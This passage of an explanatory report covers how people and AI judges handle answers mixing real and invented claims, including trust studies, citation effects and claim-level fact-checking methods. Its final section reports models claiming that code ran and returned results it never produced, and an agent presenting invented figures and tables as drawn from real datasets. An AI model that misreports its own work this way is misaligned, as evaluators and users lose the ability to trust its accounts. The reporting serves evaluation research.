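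| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Students persuaded in the fifth | Reliability rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 4.1 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 2.5 |

The assistant that was right half the time most closely resembles a source of blended answers. The students noticed that it made more mistakes than the assistant that was always right, but they rated it almost as reliable. When it argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation, it persuaded 71% of the students.

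Those persuasion rates are high partly because the fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of students would have switched answers by chance. GPT-4.5 was also trying to persuade them, whereas most factual answers aren't meant to persuade.

People needed feedback to learn which assistant to trust. Across the experiments, those who found out the correct answers followed an assistant with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues found no advantage for the accurate assistant. They point out that people usually ask about things they don't already know and that feedback in ordinary life often comes late or never. A reader who doesn't look up Port Ellery may never learn that the answer was partly invented.

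### Errors planted in useful material

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They gave 77 people practical tasks to complete with a GPT-4 chatbot and planted plausible errors in its answers. In one task, participants summarised a 700-word scientific article, and the chatbot's summary contained 11 altered facts. One changed the purpose of sneezing from flushing out particulates to flushing out cells. In another task, participants planned a trip to Copenhagen using suggestions with 20 planted errors, including wrong admission prices and attractions that weren't there. The score for each of these tasks was the share of planted errors that ended up in the participant's work, so it counted false details and inventions together.

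The researchers also recorded clicks, scrolling and copying. In the travel task, people who kept many of the errors tended to copy and paste five or six times a minute, often taking whole paragraphs. Those who kept fewer errors copied less, sometimes edited what they had pasted, and were more likely to read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot. Someone who copies a whole paragraph can easily pass on a blend, because any invented attraction is copied with the real ones.

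In a third task, ranking survival equipment, some participants hesitated and questioned the chatbot before accepting its answer. The researchers had instructed it to defend its errors with convincing reasons, so questioning it was no substitute for checking another source. Models without that instruction don't always defend their errors, but a second answer from the same model still isn't independent evidence.

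The study links habits to errors but doesn't show that the habits caused them. A participant who was bored or short of time might both copy more and check less. Each task had a 15-minute limit, and the researchers made the tasks hard so that people would need the chatbot to finish.

### What citations add

Citations could help readers spot invented examples, but they can also make an answer look reliable to people who never follow them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links from a web search for pages related to the answer, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

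The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations added 0.39 points to the rating and that making them random removed 0.27, leaving a net gain of about 0.13. They conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random. The estimates fit that conclusion, but the remaining effect is small.

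The software searched for even the relevant citations after the model had finished writing, so they weren't sources for the answers and could support a claim only if they happened to cover the same subject. They still increased trust more than the random citations did. In a blended answer, a real link on the same topic could similarly make an invented example beside it seem more credible.

Participants moved the mouse over a citation to see its address in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. They gave these answers lower trust ratings, but the experiment can't show whether checking lowered trust or people who already had doubts were more likely to check.

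Citations can still help a reader who checks them. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review an experiment in which source links reduced reliance on incorrect answers, while explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect ones. They suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without doing so. This is compatible with Ding and colleagues' result, since a link can raise trust in general and still help someone reject a particular false answer.

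### When the reader is another model

AI agents increasingly work from material that other software has prepared, so they too can act on invented evidence. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models questions that nobody could reliably answer, such as whether Bitcoin's price would be higher in 30 days. Each model could answer with a probability, search the web or decline. Declining was the right choice, and Aggarwal counted any decision to answer as a commitment.

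Some prompts included a panel of professional-looking market indicators. Aggarwal fabricated panels by replacing the numbers with values for the same asset from a different date and adjusting them so they didn't contradict one another.

| What the model saw | Share of decisions that were commitments |
|---|---|
| No full panel | 24.5% |
| A full panel of real data | 37.6% |
| Real prices with fabricated indicators | 38.3% |
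| A panel with every number fabricated | 36.8% |

The fabricated panels led to about as many commitments as the real one. But the models in the "no panel" condition still saw the price, its recent change and two indicators, so the comparison is between a little market data and a lot. The mixed panel, which combined real and fabricated figures, is the closest to a blended answer.

Four models never committed and three nearly always did, regardless of the panel. Most of the average increase came from three other models, all Claude models. They committed 1.4% of the time without the full panel and 40.3% with either the real or the fully fabricated panel. With the mixed panel, their rate was about 11 points higher than with the real panel.

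Many of the commitments were also weak. In a related test on share prices, the models answered 54.0% of the time when they saw a full panel, but only 7.5% of responses gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%. The models had no way to identify the fabricated numbers, and the real ones couldn't settle the question. The experiment therefore shows that a detailed display can lead some models to answer whether or not its contents are true, but not that they would miss a fabrication they could check. In the share-price test, commitments fell to 3.5% when the panel visibly belonged to a different company.

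### How many items a reader has to check

Suppose an answer lists ten examples, and each has a 90% chance of being real, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are real is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If each item in a ten-item list has a 90% chance of being real, the list contains at least one invention about 65% of the time. If a reader checks five items and finds that all five are real, the chance that the other five are also real is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the reader checks nine and all are real, the chance that the last one is real is still 90%, so a reader who needs to be certain has to check all ten.

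A few successful checks can therefore make a reader too confident. Someone who looks up London, Stockholm and Singapore in the congestion-charge answer will find three true statements, and may reasonably think the rest is true too. But if the items are independent, those checks provide no information about Port Ellery.

### After a reader finds an invention

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 31% described a significant loss, 20% a minor loss and 49% no change. One participant wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". This participant was reacting to an example of a hallucination in the survey, so the survey caused some of the distrust it recorded.

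Ryser and colleagues conclude that people mostly adjust their trust to the situation instead of abandoning it. One participant fully trusted ChatGPT when a mistake wouldn't matter, but trusted it only 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct. This pattern was less common in the written answers than the conclusion suggests. The researchers found it in 11% of responses about trust, while 25% of participants described checking more when the consequences were greater. These were mostly open-ended questions, so some people may adjust their trust without mentioning it. On a more direct question, 51% said they checked answers selectively, 38% always and 11% never. Some who claimed to check everything also admitted accepting ChatGPT's summaries uncritically.

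Invented information may damage trust more than an ordinary mistake. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies by chatbots, found distrust in 17.5% of people's reactions to a hallucination and 9.2% of their reactions to a factual error. After a hallucination, people also more often said that their future trust would depend on how the system performed (20.1% compared with 11.8%). The errors may also have differed in seriousness, so the gap isn't necessarily due to invention.

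Trust may also depend on how readers explain the error. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) describes how research on trust distinguishes failures of competence, such as a mistake, from failures of integrity, such as dishonesty. An invented source can look like either. When Jones and colleagues asked students about the assistant that was always wrong, the students thought an honest mistake and a deliberate attempt to mislead were about equally likely. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* also cites evidence that apologies and promises don't fully restore trust after repeated failures, while a demonstrated improvement can.

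Finding a bad citation doesn't always make people distrust what follows. Ding and colleagues found no significant drop in trust in later answers among participants who had checked a random link. But an irrelevant link may seem like a technical fault, and a source that doesn't exist is harder to excuse.

### An expert declaration and a consultancy report

Professional readers can treat one invented detail as a reason to reject a whole document. *Kohls v. Ellison* challenged, in federal court, a Minnesota law against using deepfakes to influence elections. The state submitted an expert declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and misinformation. Along with real research, the declaration cited two articles that don't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o while drafting and had left placeholders for citations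 he meant to add. The model had apparently filled them in.

On January 10, 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected version. She accepted that Hancock's explanation was plausible but wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She said the problem remained even if the errors were innocent and the statements they supported were accurate. A court relies on an expert's declaration partly because it is sworn to be true, so the false references undermined more than the sentences they were attached to. Her distrust did not extend to the state's other expert, Jevin West, whose declaration she allowed.

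The consultancy Deloitte charged Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about A$440,000 to review a system that automates penalties for people receiving unemployment benefits. After the department published the report in July 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version released in October disclosed the use of GPT-4o, removed the quotation, and cut the reference list from 141 entries to 127. Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee.

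The department stood by the report's substance and left its recommendations unchanged, while Rudge argued that nobody could trust recommendations that rested on such a flawed method. Who was right depends on how Deloitte reached the recommendations. An invented academic reference elsewhere in the report would be weak evidence against a recommendation based on tests of the computer system, but the invented quotation would matter much more for one based on the legal analysis. Removing the bad references doesn't show readers what work supported the recommendations.

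Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database by the researcher Damien Charlotin that listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by mid-May 2026. They observe that courts have treated invented authorities as a professional's failure to check, not as an excusable error by a tool.

### When doubting the rest is rational

It can look unfair to doubt nine true examples because the tenth is invented. But an invention is also evidence about how somebody produced the answer. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a source is careful and invents 1% of its items, and a 20% chance that it is careless and invents 30%. Before any checks, the expected rate of invention is:

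0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.068, or 6.8%

The reader now checks one item at random and finds that it is invented. A careless source is much more likely to produce this result, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the source is careless becomes:

(0.2 × 0.30) / 0.068 ≈ 0.88

The expected rate for the next item is then:

0.88 × 0.30 + 0.12 × 0.01 ≈ 0.27

| Result of one random check | Chance that the source is careless | Expected rate of invention for the next item |
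|---|---|---|
| No check yet | 20% | 6.8% |
| The item is real | 15% | 5.4% |
| The item is invented | 88% | 27% |

Finding one invented item raises the rate of invention a reader expects by about 20 percentage points, while finding one real item lowers it by less than 1.5. After finding an invented item, the reader would need ten real ones in a row to bring the expected rate back below 6.8%. This is some reason to lose trust quickly and regain it slowly.

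The size of the jump depends on the starting assumptions. If the reader had been 99% sure that the source was careful, the same invention would raise the expected rate from 1.3% to only 7.7%. The jump also depends on the check being random. If an opposing lawyer examines every reference and reports the worst one, the problem is real, but it is weaker evidence about the other references than the same problem found in a single random check.

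Even with a 27% chance of being invented, the next item is more likely to be real. That risk justifies checking the item before using it, but not assuming it is false. Once the reader confirms London's starting date with Transport for London, the reliability of the original answer no longer matters for that date.

### Discounting by type of claim

The calculation treats the source as equally careful or careless about everything, but models are much better with some facts than others. As Kalai and colleagues argue, facts that appear only once in the training text are especially risky. Suppose a list contains six well-known examples, each with a 1% chance of being invented, and four obscure ones, each with a 30% chance. The expected number of inventions is:

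6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.30 = 1.26

A reader who distrusts every item equally would give each the average invention rate of 12.6%, which is far too high for the well-known examples and far too low for the obscure ones. If the reader can check only four items, checking the obscure ones will catch 95% of the expected inventions, compared with 40% for a random four. The six unchecked items would then all be real about 94% of the time.

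Blanchard and colleagues' review gives some support to sorting claims by subject. In one trial they cite, a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, warning people about AI as a source made them more sceptical of it in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. Descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail worked better, helping people catch errors in three kinds of task. However, none of the studies they review compared risky and less risky subjects within the same experiment, so the benefit of sorting claims this way remains uncertain.

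The stakes determine how much harm an error would do, and therefore how much checking is worthwhile, but a reader can't tell from them which claims are likely to be wrong. Someone preparing a court filing has good reason to check every citation, while someone choosing a novel can be less careful, even though invented titles might be just as common as invented citations.

Readers who trust a model less on some subjects also need to know where it is likely to be wrong. Obscurity is an imperfect guide, because a model can attribute an invented title to a famous author, as happened in the Sun-Times reading list. It may be safer to consider the type of claim as well as its subject, and to check titles, quotations and exact figures even when the people named are well known.

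Sometimes one false item justifies trusting others less. If a report states that someone checked all of its references and one turns out to be invented, the statement is false or the check was poor. Either way, the reader has less reason to trust the other references. If the same report contains a calculation from an attached data file, the reader can still run it again without relying on the references.

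## How can each claim in an answer be checked against evidence?

Checking an answer one claim at a time lets a reader keep the true parts and discard the rest. Researchers have built programs that do this, mostly to compare models, and the fullest versions follow six steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information.
2. Make each claim self-contained. The congestion-charge answer contains the sentence "Singapore started in 1975", which on its own is a false statement about a country. The revised claim is that Singapore's charge on drivers started in 1975.
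3. Decide whether evidence could settle the claim. Opinions, advice and fiction drop out here.
4. Retrieve evidence from a supplied document, an encyclopedia or a web search.
5. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
6. Combine the verdicts into a score.

A program also needs a way to skip sentences that have nothing to check. One prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lets the model report that a sentence contains no verifiable claim, or that it can't make the sentence self-contained. Without those options, the program searches for evidence on a claim that isn't in the answer.

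### From FActScore to BAFE

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checks atomic claims because whole sentences are too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers $4 per biography to check the claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's claims, but the figure ranged from 80% for the best-known people down to 16% for the most obscure. The researchers also automated the checking, and their automated version estimated these scores with an error of less than 2%.

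FActScore checks each claim against a single Wikipedia page. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a generated biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that includes the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The claim is true, but the evidence is on the film's page, not Flaherty's, so FActScore marks it as unsupported. FActScore also skips the second step, so it is left with claims about "the film" that don't identify which film.

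SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead. It rewrites each claim to be self-contained, discards claims that seem irrelevant to the question, and by default runs five searches for each remaining claim. This gives it access to far more information than one page contains, but it is slow.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) took the third step in *VERISCORE*. They objected that FActScore and SAFE extract everything in a text, including examples and hypotheticals, and can therefore penalise a model unfairly. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. It uses the neighbouring sentences as context during extraction, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Three people compared VeriScore's claims with another set and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments.

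Zhao and colleagues built a checker called BAFE for their 2025 study of response length. It first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If that fails, it rewrites the claim and runs one Google search. Three people with full internet access labelled 786 claims from biographies to test BAFE, and the majority label counted as correct.

| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Minutes per response |
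|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.021 | 0.67 |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.493 | 28.70 |
| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.067 | 7.17 |

BAFE agreed with people more often than SAFE did, while running at most a fifth as many searches per claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SAFE's repeated searches mostly return duplicates, and that search snippets lack the context of a full page. The comparison somewhat favours BAFE, because BAFE's developers ran the comparison on biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages. It also leaves out VeriScore.

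### Precision and coverage

Suppose an answer contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them. Its factual precision is then:

P = S / T

A model can get 100% by writing one safe sentence. SAFE and VeriScore therefore also measure coverage, by setting a target of K supported claims:

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, so it is low if either is low. *HalluLens* (2025) gives an example from SAFE's original tests, in which Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of any model (92.8%) but an F1@64 of only 73.5%.

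The choice of K is partly arbitrary. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in all the models' answers, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the group of models could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for the same answers.

### Scoring the congestion-charge answer

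The congestion-charge answer lists six cases, each containing three claims: the place is a real city, it charges drivers, and the date is right.

| Case | Real city | Charges drivers | Date | Whole case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | Supported | Supported | Supported | Correct |
| Stockholm | Supported | Supported | Supported | Correct |
| Singapore | Supported | Supported | Supported | Correct |
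| Milan | Supported | Supported | Supported | Correct |
| Manchester | Supported | Contradicted | Contradicted | Wrong |
| Port Ellery | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Wrong |

Thirteen of the 18 claims have support, so factual precision is 72%. The score by case is four of six, or 67%. The claim-level score is higher because "Manchester is a city in England" counts as true, though it doesn't help answer the question. The answer doesn't state that claim, but programs that split text very finely often extract a sentence's unstated assumptions. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had extracted "Longwood House is a place" from a text about a museum.

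An honest answer could have listed only the four real schemes, with all 12 of its claims supported. If K is 12, that answer has an F1@K of 100% and the blended one has 84%. The gap shrinks as K grows. When S is no larger than K, F1@K simplifies to 2S / (T + K), and the blended answer scores higher once K is above 60. At K = 64, it gets 31.7% and the honest answer gets 31.6%, because the blended answer has one more supported claim, that Manchester is a city. A target of 64 suits long essays more than short lists, but the example shows that padding can raise an answer's score on a measure of coverage if the target is too high.

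If the answer had introduced its last case with "Suppose a harbour town, call it Port Ellery, charged drivers at its gates", the example would not be a claim about the world, so a checker should exclude it.

| Scoring | Port Ellery presented as real | Port Ellery labelled and excluded |
|---|---|---|
| By claim | 13 of 18 (72%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| By case | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

A naive checker would also give the labelled version 72%, because it would extract claims such as "Port Ellery charges drivers at its gates" without the word "suppose" and find no evidence for them. Labelling an invented example would therefore not improve a model's score, but leaving the example out would raise it by 15 points.

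VeriScore's third step is meant to prevent this. When Song and colleagues ran VeriScore on stories GPT-4 had written, it extracted only 0.03 claims per sentence, compared with 2.08 for biographies. But a whole story is an easy case. For a factual answer, VeriScore's extractor reads the question, the current sentence, up to three sentences before it and one after. If a hypothetical lasts several sentences, the word "suppose" can fall outside that window, and the later sentences about Port Ellery look like ordinary claims.

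### True claims that add nothing

Adding obvious statements to an answer raises its factual precision without making it more useful. If the blended answer included 18 more statements such as "London has roads", its score would rise from 13 of 18 to 31 of 36, or 86%, but every error would remain. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score. They found that models trained to write such text easily exceeded 80% precision.

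Their remedy is a filter between splitting and checking. It starts from statements that hold for anything of the relevant kind, such as "this person exists", and gives each claim c a weight:

w(c) = −log P(c | those statements)

A claim that is nearly certain gets a weight close to zero. The filter then chooses claims so that none implies another and their total weight is as high as possible. In the congestion-charge answer, "London has charged drivers since 2003" implies that London charges drivers, and "London is a city" has almost no weight. The filter would probably keep one claim per case, giving a score of four out of six.

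This problem is small in text that nobody has optimized for the score. *DnDScore* (2024) applied the same filter to ordinary generated text, and most scores changed by no more than two percent. The problem grows when developers train a model to score well. Amatya and colleagues re-created a training method that rewards supported claims and found true but irrelevant ones in 36% of the resulting biographies. The reward also rose with the number of such claims. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on more general requests, for all the models that wrote long answers. These drops are upper limits, because people agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals.

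Counting claims equally also hides errors in the most important one. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) took answers to 6,733 questions and falsified only the most important fact in each. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, they changed Apache to Sioux. FActScore fell by only about 5 to 7%. Their alternative has a model mark the claims vital to the question and flags the answer if any of those lacks support. For the congestion-charge answer, the vital claims are that each of the six places charges drivers. Two of these claims lack support, so the answer would be flagged even if every date were correct.

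Vital claims, meaning those that directly answer the question, may also be harder to check. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Only a quarter of the claims were vital. All six AI models they tested as checkers were less accurate on vital claims than on supplementary ones, by 4 to 12 percentage points, although the gap was statistically significant for only three.

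### Does "unsupported" mean "false"?

BAFE treats any claim that fails both of its searches as a factual error, and VeriScore puts contradicted and inconclusive claims in one "unsupported" category. Most claims in that category aren't known to be false. When Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using search results, the results supported 55% of them, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for 42%.

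The measured error rate depends heavily on whether claims with insufficient evidence count as errors. In the labels that Niwa and colleagues collected, excluding opinions and other statements that evidence can't settle, 929 claims were supported, 250 were refuted, and 559 had insufficient evidence. Leaving out those 559 gives an error rate of 21% (250 of 1,179), while counting them as errors gives 47% (809 of 1,738). The searches had almost always found pages to read, so these claims were mostly left unresolved because the pages didn't settle them.

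Counting every claim VeriScore rejects as an error makes models look worse than they are. Two of Amatya's colleagues checked 300 of VeriScore's verdicts by hand. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If those rates held generally, evidence would support about 57% of the claims in their untrained model's biographies, compared with its measured precision of 35%.

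But ignoring open claims would catch fewer inventions, because no source contradicts Port Ellery. How much the lack of evidence should count depends on the kind of claim. A town that had charged drivers since 2011 would have left council pages, news reports and complaints from motorists, so an empty search is strong evidence against it. An empty search is only weak evidence about whether a minor official once owned a dog. Min and colleagues' annotators reasoned similarly when one system listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the actress Julia Faye's notable films. They rejected the claim because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned the other. In a sample of 30 claims marked unsupported, 7 were of this type.

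Some newer evaluations, including *Beyond Precision* (2026), report supported, unsupported and contradicted claims separately. This preserves more information, but unsupported and contradicted claims are hard to tell apart. In *LLMpedia* (2026), an expert reviewed an AI judge's verdicts, and agreement was lowest on "refuted", at 82% with Wikipedia as evidence and 70% with web pages. Disagreements were usually about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just didn't mention it.

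### Support from a document and truth about the world

Whether a document supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true, since a document can support a false claim or omit a true one. If someone gives a model a report that wrongly lists Manchester among working schemes and asks for a summary, a summary that includes Manchester is faithful to the report. Faithfulness is usually the right test for a summary, but an answer to an open question about what cities have done should be tested for truth, and the document is only a means of establishing that.

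Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, built a checker for the first task. It divides the supplied document into passages and scores each claim c as follows:

score(c) = (highest probability that any passage supports c) − (highest probability that any passage contradicts c)

A claim the document doesn't mention scores near zero, and a claim it contradicts scores below zero. The program takes the geometric mean of the scores, which a single weak claim can pull down sharply, and fails the whole answer if any score is zero or less. This strictness makes sense for a medical summary, where one false statement can cause harm, but it would be a poor way to compare two long answers that each contain a mistake.

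Benchmarks often confuse faithfulness with correctness. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 short answers for factual correctness. AI judges then labeled the same answers twice, using one prompt about faithfulness to a brief reference answer and another about correctness. The human labelers found no hallucination in 499 of the answers.

| Judge | Prompt | Good answers wrongly flagged | Hallucinations missed |
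|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Faithfulness | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Correctness | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithfulness | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correctness | 54 | 58 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the good answers, mostly because they added true details that the reference didn't include. Claude Opus 4.7 applied the same prompt much more leniently. The two judges' results were much closer with the correctness prompt. So a benchmark could report very different hallucination rates for the same answers, depending on the judge and the wording of the prompt.

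The choice of evidence also changes the results. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of models changed. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) scored paragraphs about scientific concepts with two checkers, one using a survey article as evidence and the other using the web. The two sets of scores barely correlated (r = 0.22). A factual precision score therefore means little unless the evaluator names the source of evidence.

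### What splitting loses

Atomic claims are easy to check partly because they omit details. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments". Splitting this sentence finely produces the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million, which a checker may reject after finding the total that includes overseas departments. VeriScore keeps the whole sentence as one claim, so if the year were wrong, the model would also lose credit for the correct population figure.

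Their method, TriQua, stores a core statement with its qualifiers attached. It searches for evidence using the statement and all its qualifiers together, but scores each part separately. In the France example, the population, the year and the exclusion each count as one unit, so an error in the year alone gives a score of two out of three. On biographies that people had already scored, TriQua's average error was about 4 to 10% smaller than VeriScore's. The congestion-charge answer also needs its qualifiers. Stockholm made its charge permanent in 2007 "after a trial", and a checker given only "Stockholm's charge began in 2007" could reject that claim on finding that drivers had paid during the trial in 2006.

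Splitting an answer into separate claims can also let a misleading answer pass. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes claims that look well supported until a missing condition or omitted fact defeats them. Suppose the answer had said that Greater Manchester drew up plans for a peak-time charge and tied them to a £3 billion transport package. Both claims are true, but in a list of working schemes they imply that the charge went ahead. Checking each claim alone would not reveal that voters rejected it.

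### How far AI judges can be trusted

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports encouraging results for AI judges. Three of them agreed with a human annotator on 90 to 95% of 101 claims. The annotator found 46 unsupported claims, of which Gemini 3 Flash missed none and GPT-5.2 missed one. In an earlier round, two people agreed on only 88% of claims, so the judges agreed with a person about as often as another person would. However, the researchers chose the sample to balance Gemini's own verdicts, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary answers, where most claims are true.

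Models that check answers for hallucinations can have similar overall accuracy but make opposite mistakes. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Sol with cheaper models that only choose between fixed verdicts. When the task was to find conflicts with a supplied source, GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's decision model both had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on hallucinated and clean answers) of about 83%. GPT-6 Sol missed 6% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 29% of the clean ones, while the Perplexity model missed 32% and wrongly flagged 3%.

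At those rates, if 5 of 100 answers contained a hallucination, GPT-6 Sol would catch nearly all five but also flag about 27 clean answers, so 85% of its warnings would be false. The Perplexity model would catch three or four and raise about three false alarms. GPT-6 Sol would suit an evaluator who can recheck every flagged answer. Otherwise, the Perplexity model would be more suitable. GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy on factual errors was also about 82%, but it judged those from memory, without a source.

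Two checkers can also disagree about which claims fail. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two programs to check 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, an AI search feature, against the comments it drew on. One program marked 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the other marked 11.0%. Only 8.7% failed both checks. Even a single program can be inconsistent. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore's pipeline twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

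Claims in expert subjects are harder still to check. Abu Ahmad and colleagues had pairs of people with degrees in a field judge claims in that field. The pairs agreed on whether a claim was factual 72% of the time, and VeriScore agreed with them 69% of the time. Corrected for chance, both figures were only about 0.3, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. BAFE's 89% on biographies therefore doesn't show how well such a program would check an answer about, say, materials science or philosophy.

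A judge may also reach a verdict that the evidence can't justify. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), researchers removed the relevant evidence for 300 claims and left only passages collected for other claims. The right response was to leave every claim open, but a 9-billion-parameter judge reached a definite verdict on 43.

The most worrying result for blended answers is that seeing the full answer can make a model more likely to label a claim as supported. Niwa and colleagues gave judge models a claim and the passage that settled it, then repeated the test with the original question and full answer included. One open model, LLM-jp-4, went from labelling 54% of claims as supported to 93%, although it was instructed to judge only the claim. The other three open models showed a similar bias, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed much less. A judge with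 this bias could accept a claim about Port Ellery because the sentences around it are about real cities.

Hiding the rest of the answer would remove that influence, but it would also hide the word "suppose". To avoid this, an evaluator can use the full answer only in the first three steps, to extract the claims and set aside labelled hypotheticals. The evaluator then gives the judge each remaining claim with only the evidence.

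## How can an evaluator tell whether invention was disclosed and the stated work was done?

An evaluator can check that London has charged drivers since 2003, but this doesn't show that a model looked up the date before writing "I found six cities", because a model that remembered the date would write the same true sentence. *From FAIR to AWARE* describes an Earth science agent that put an inland city "approximately 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline", although its data included no such distance. The figure came from the model's training and was roughly right, so anyone who checked it on a map would have accepted it. Nothing in the answer distinguished it from the figures that did come from the data.

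Checking whether a claim is true can also wrongly penalise a labelled hypothetical, so evaluators need to look at more than the claim. For agents, that includes the log of the run (the trace).

| What the evaluator looks at | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| The claim and outside evidence | Whether the claim is true |
| The wording around the claim | Whether the answer labels it as invented |
| The trace | Whether the stated work took place |
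| The cited source | Whether the source supports the claim |

An evaluator needs to check that the numbers came from the cited source, even when that source is real. The Earth science agent's developers also found invented lookup tables that cited real datasets. Confirming that the datasets existed would not have shown that the tables were invented, because the numbers did not come from them.

### Calculations that never ran

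A model can get the right answer and still invent the check that supposedly confirmed it. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports such cases from a benchmark of 436 textbook problems. In the benchmark's main format, the model writes a short program, and the benchmark's software runs it and grades the output. The researchers could therefore compare the program's real output with any output the model described in its text.

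Researchers searched the responses of eight model configurations for wording that claimed a computer had run a calculation and returned a result. The search flagged 26 responses, and two automated annotators judged each one by a written rule. A response counted as fabricated if it presented a completed run as fact, and honest if it only described a plan, hedged or worked the problem by hand. The annotators agreed on 25 of the 26. Two experts read the ten responses judged fabricated, along with the programs and their real output, and confirmed all ten.

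In one case, ClimateGPT-70B wrote a correct program, then showed a session in which a nonexistent grading module returned 1,500,000. The program actually returns 0.000005, the right answer, and the benchmark marked the response correct because it graded only the program's output. In another case, Qwen-3.6-27B listed nine results and attributed them to the code, but the figures differed from the real output at the seventh digit. The difference is too small to matter in most uses, but it shows that the model had predicted the output instead of reading it.

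Grading only the final answer can reward this behaviour. Ran and colleagues re-examined a response from AtmosSci-Bench, an earlier multiple-choice benchmark, in which a model described output that matched the correct option. The model's code used a reversed formula and would have given about 4.63 for the first quantity, not the 3.87 it described. The benchmark scored the answer as correct.

The ten confirmed cases are a lower bound because a search for particular wording misses any response that presents an invented result in other words. The audit also excluded the models' reasoning traces, and the experts reviewed only responses that the annotators had already judged fabricated. If each configuration attempted every problem three times in both formats, the search covered roughly 21,000 responses, but dividing ten by that number would not give a reliable rate. Ran and colleagues present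 the audit as evidence that fabricated execution happens and can recur, since two of the fabrications appeared in the same form in a second run.

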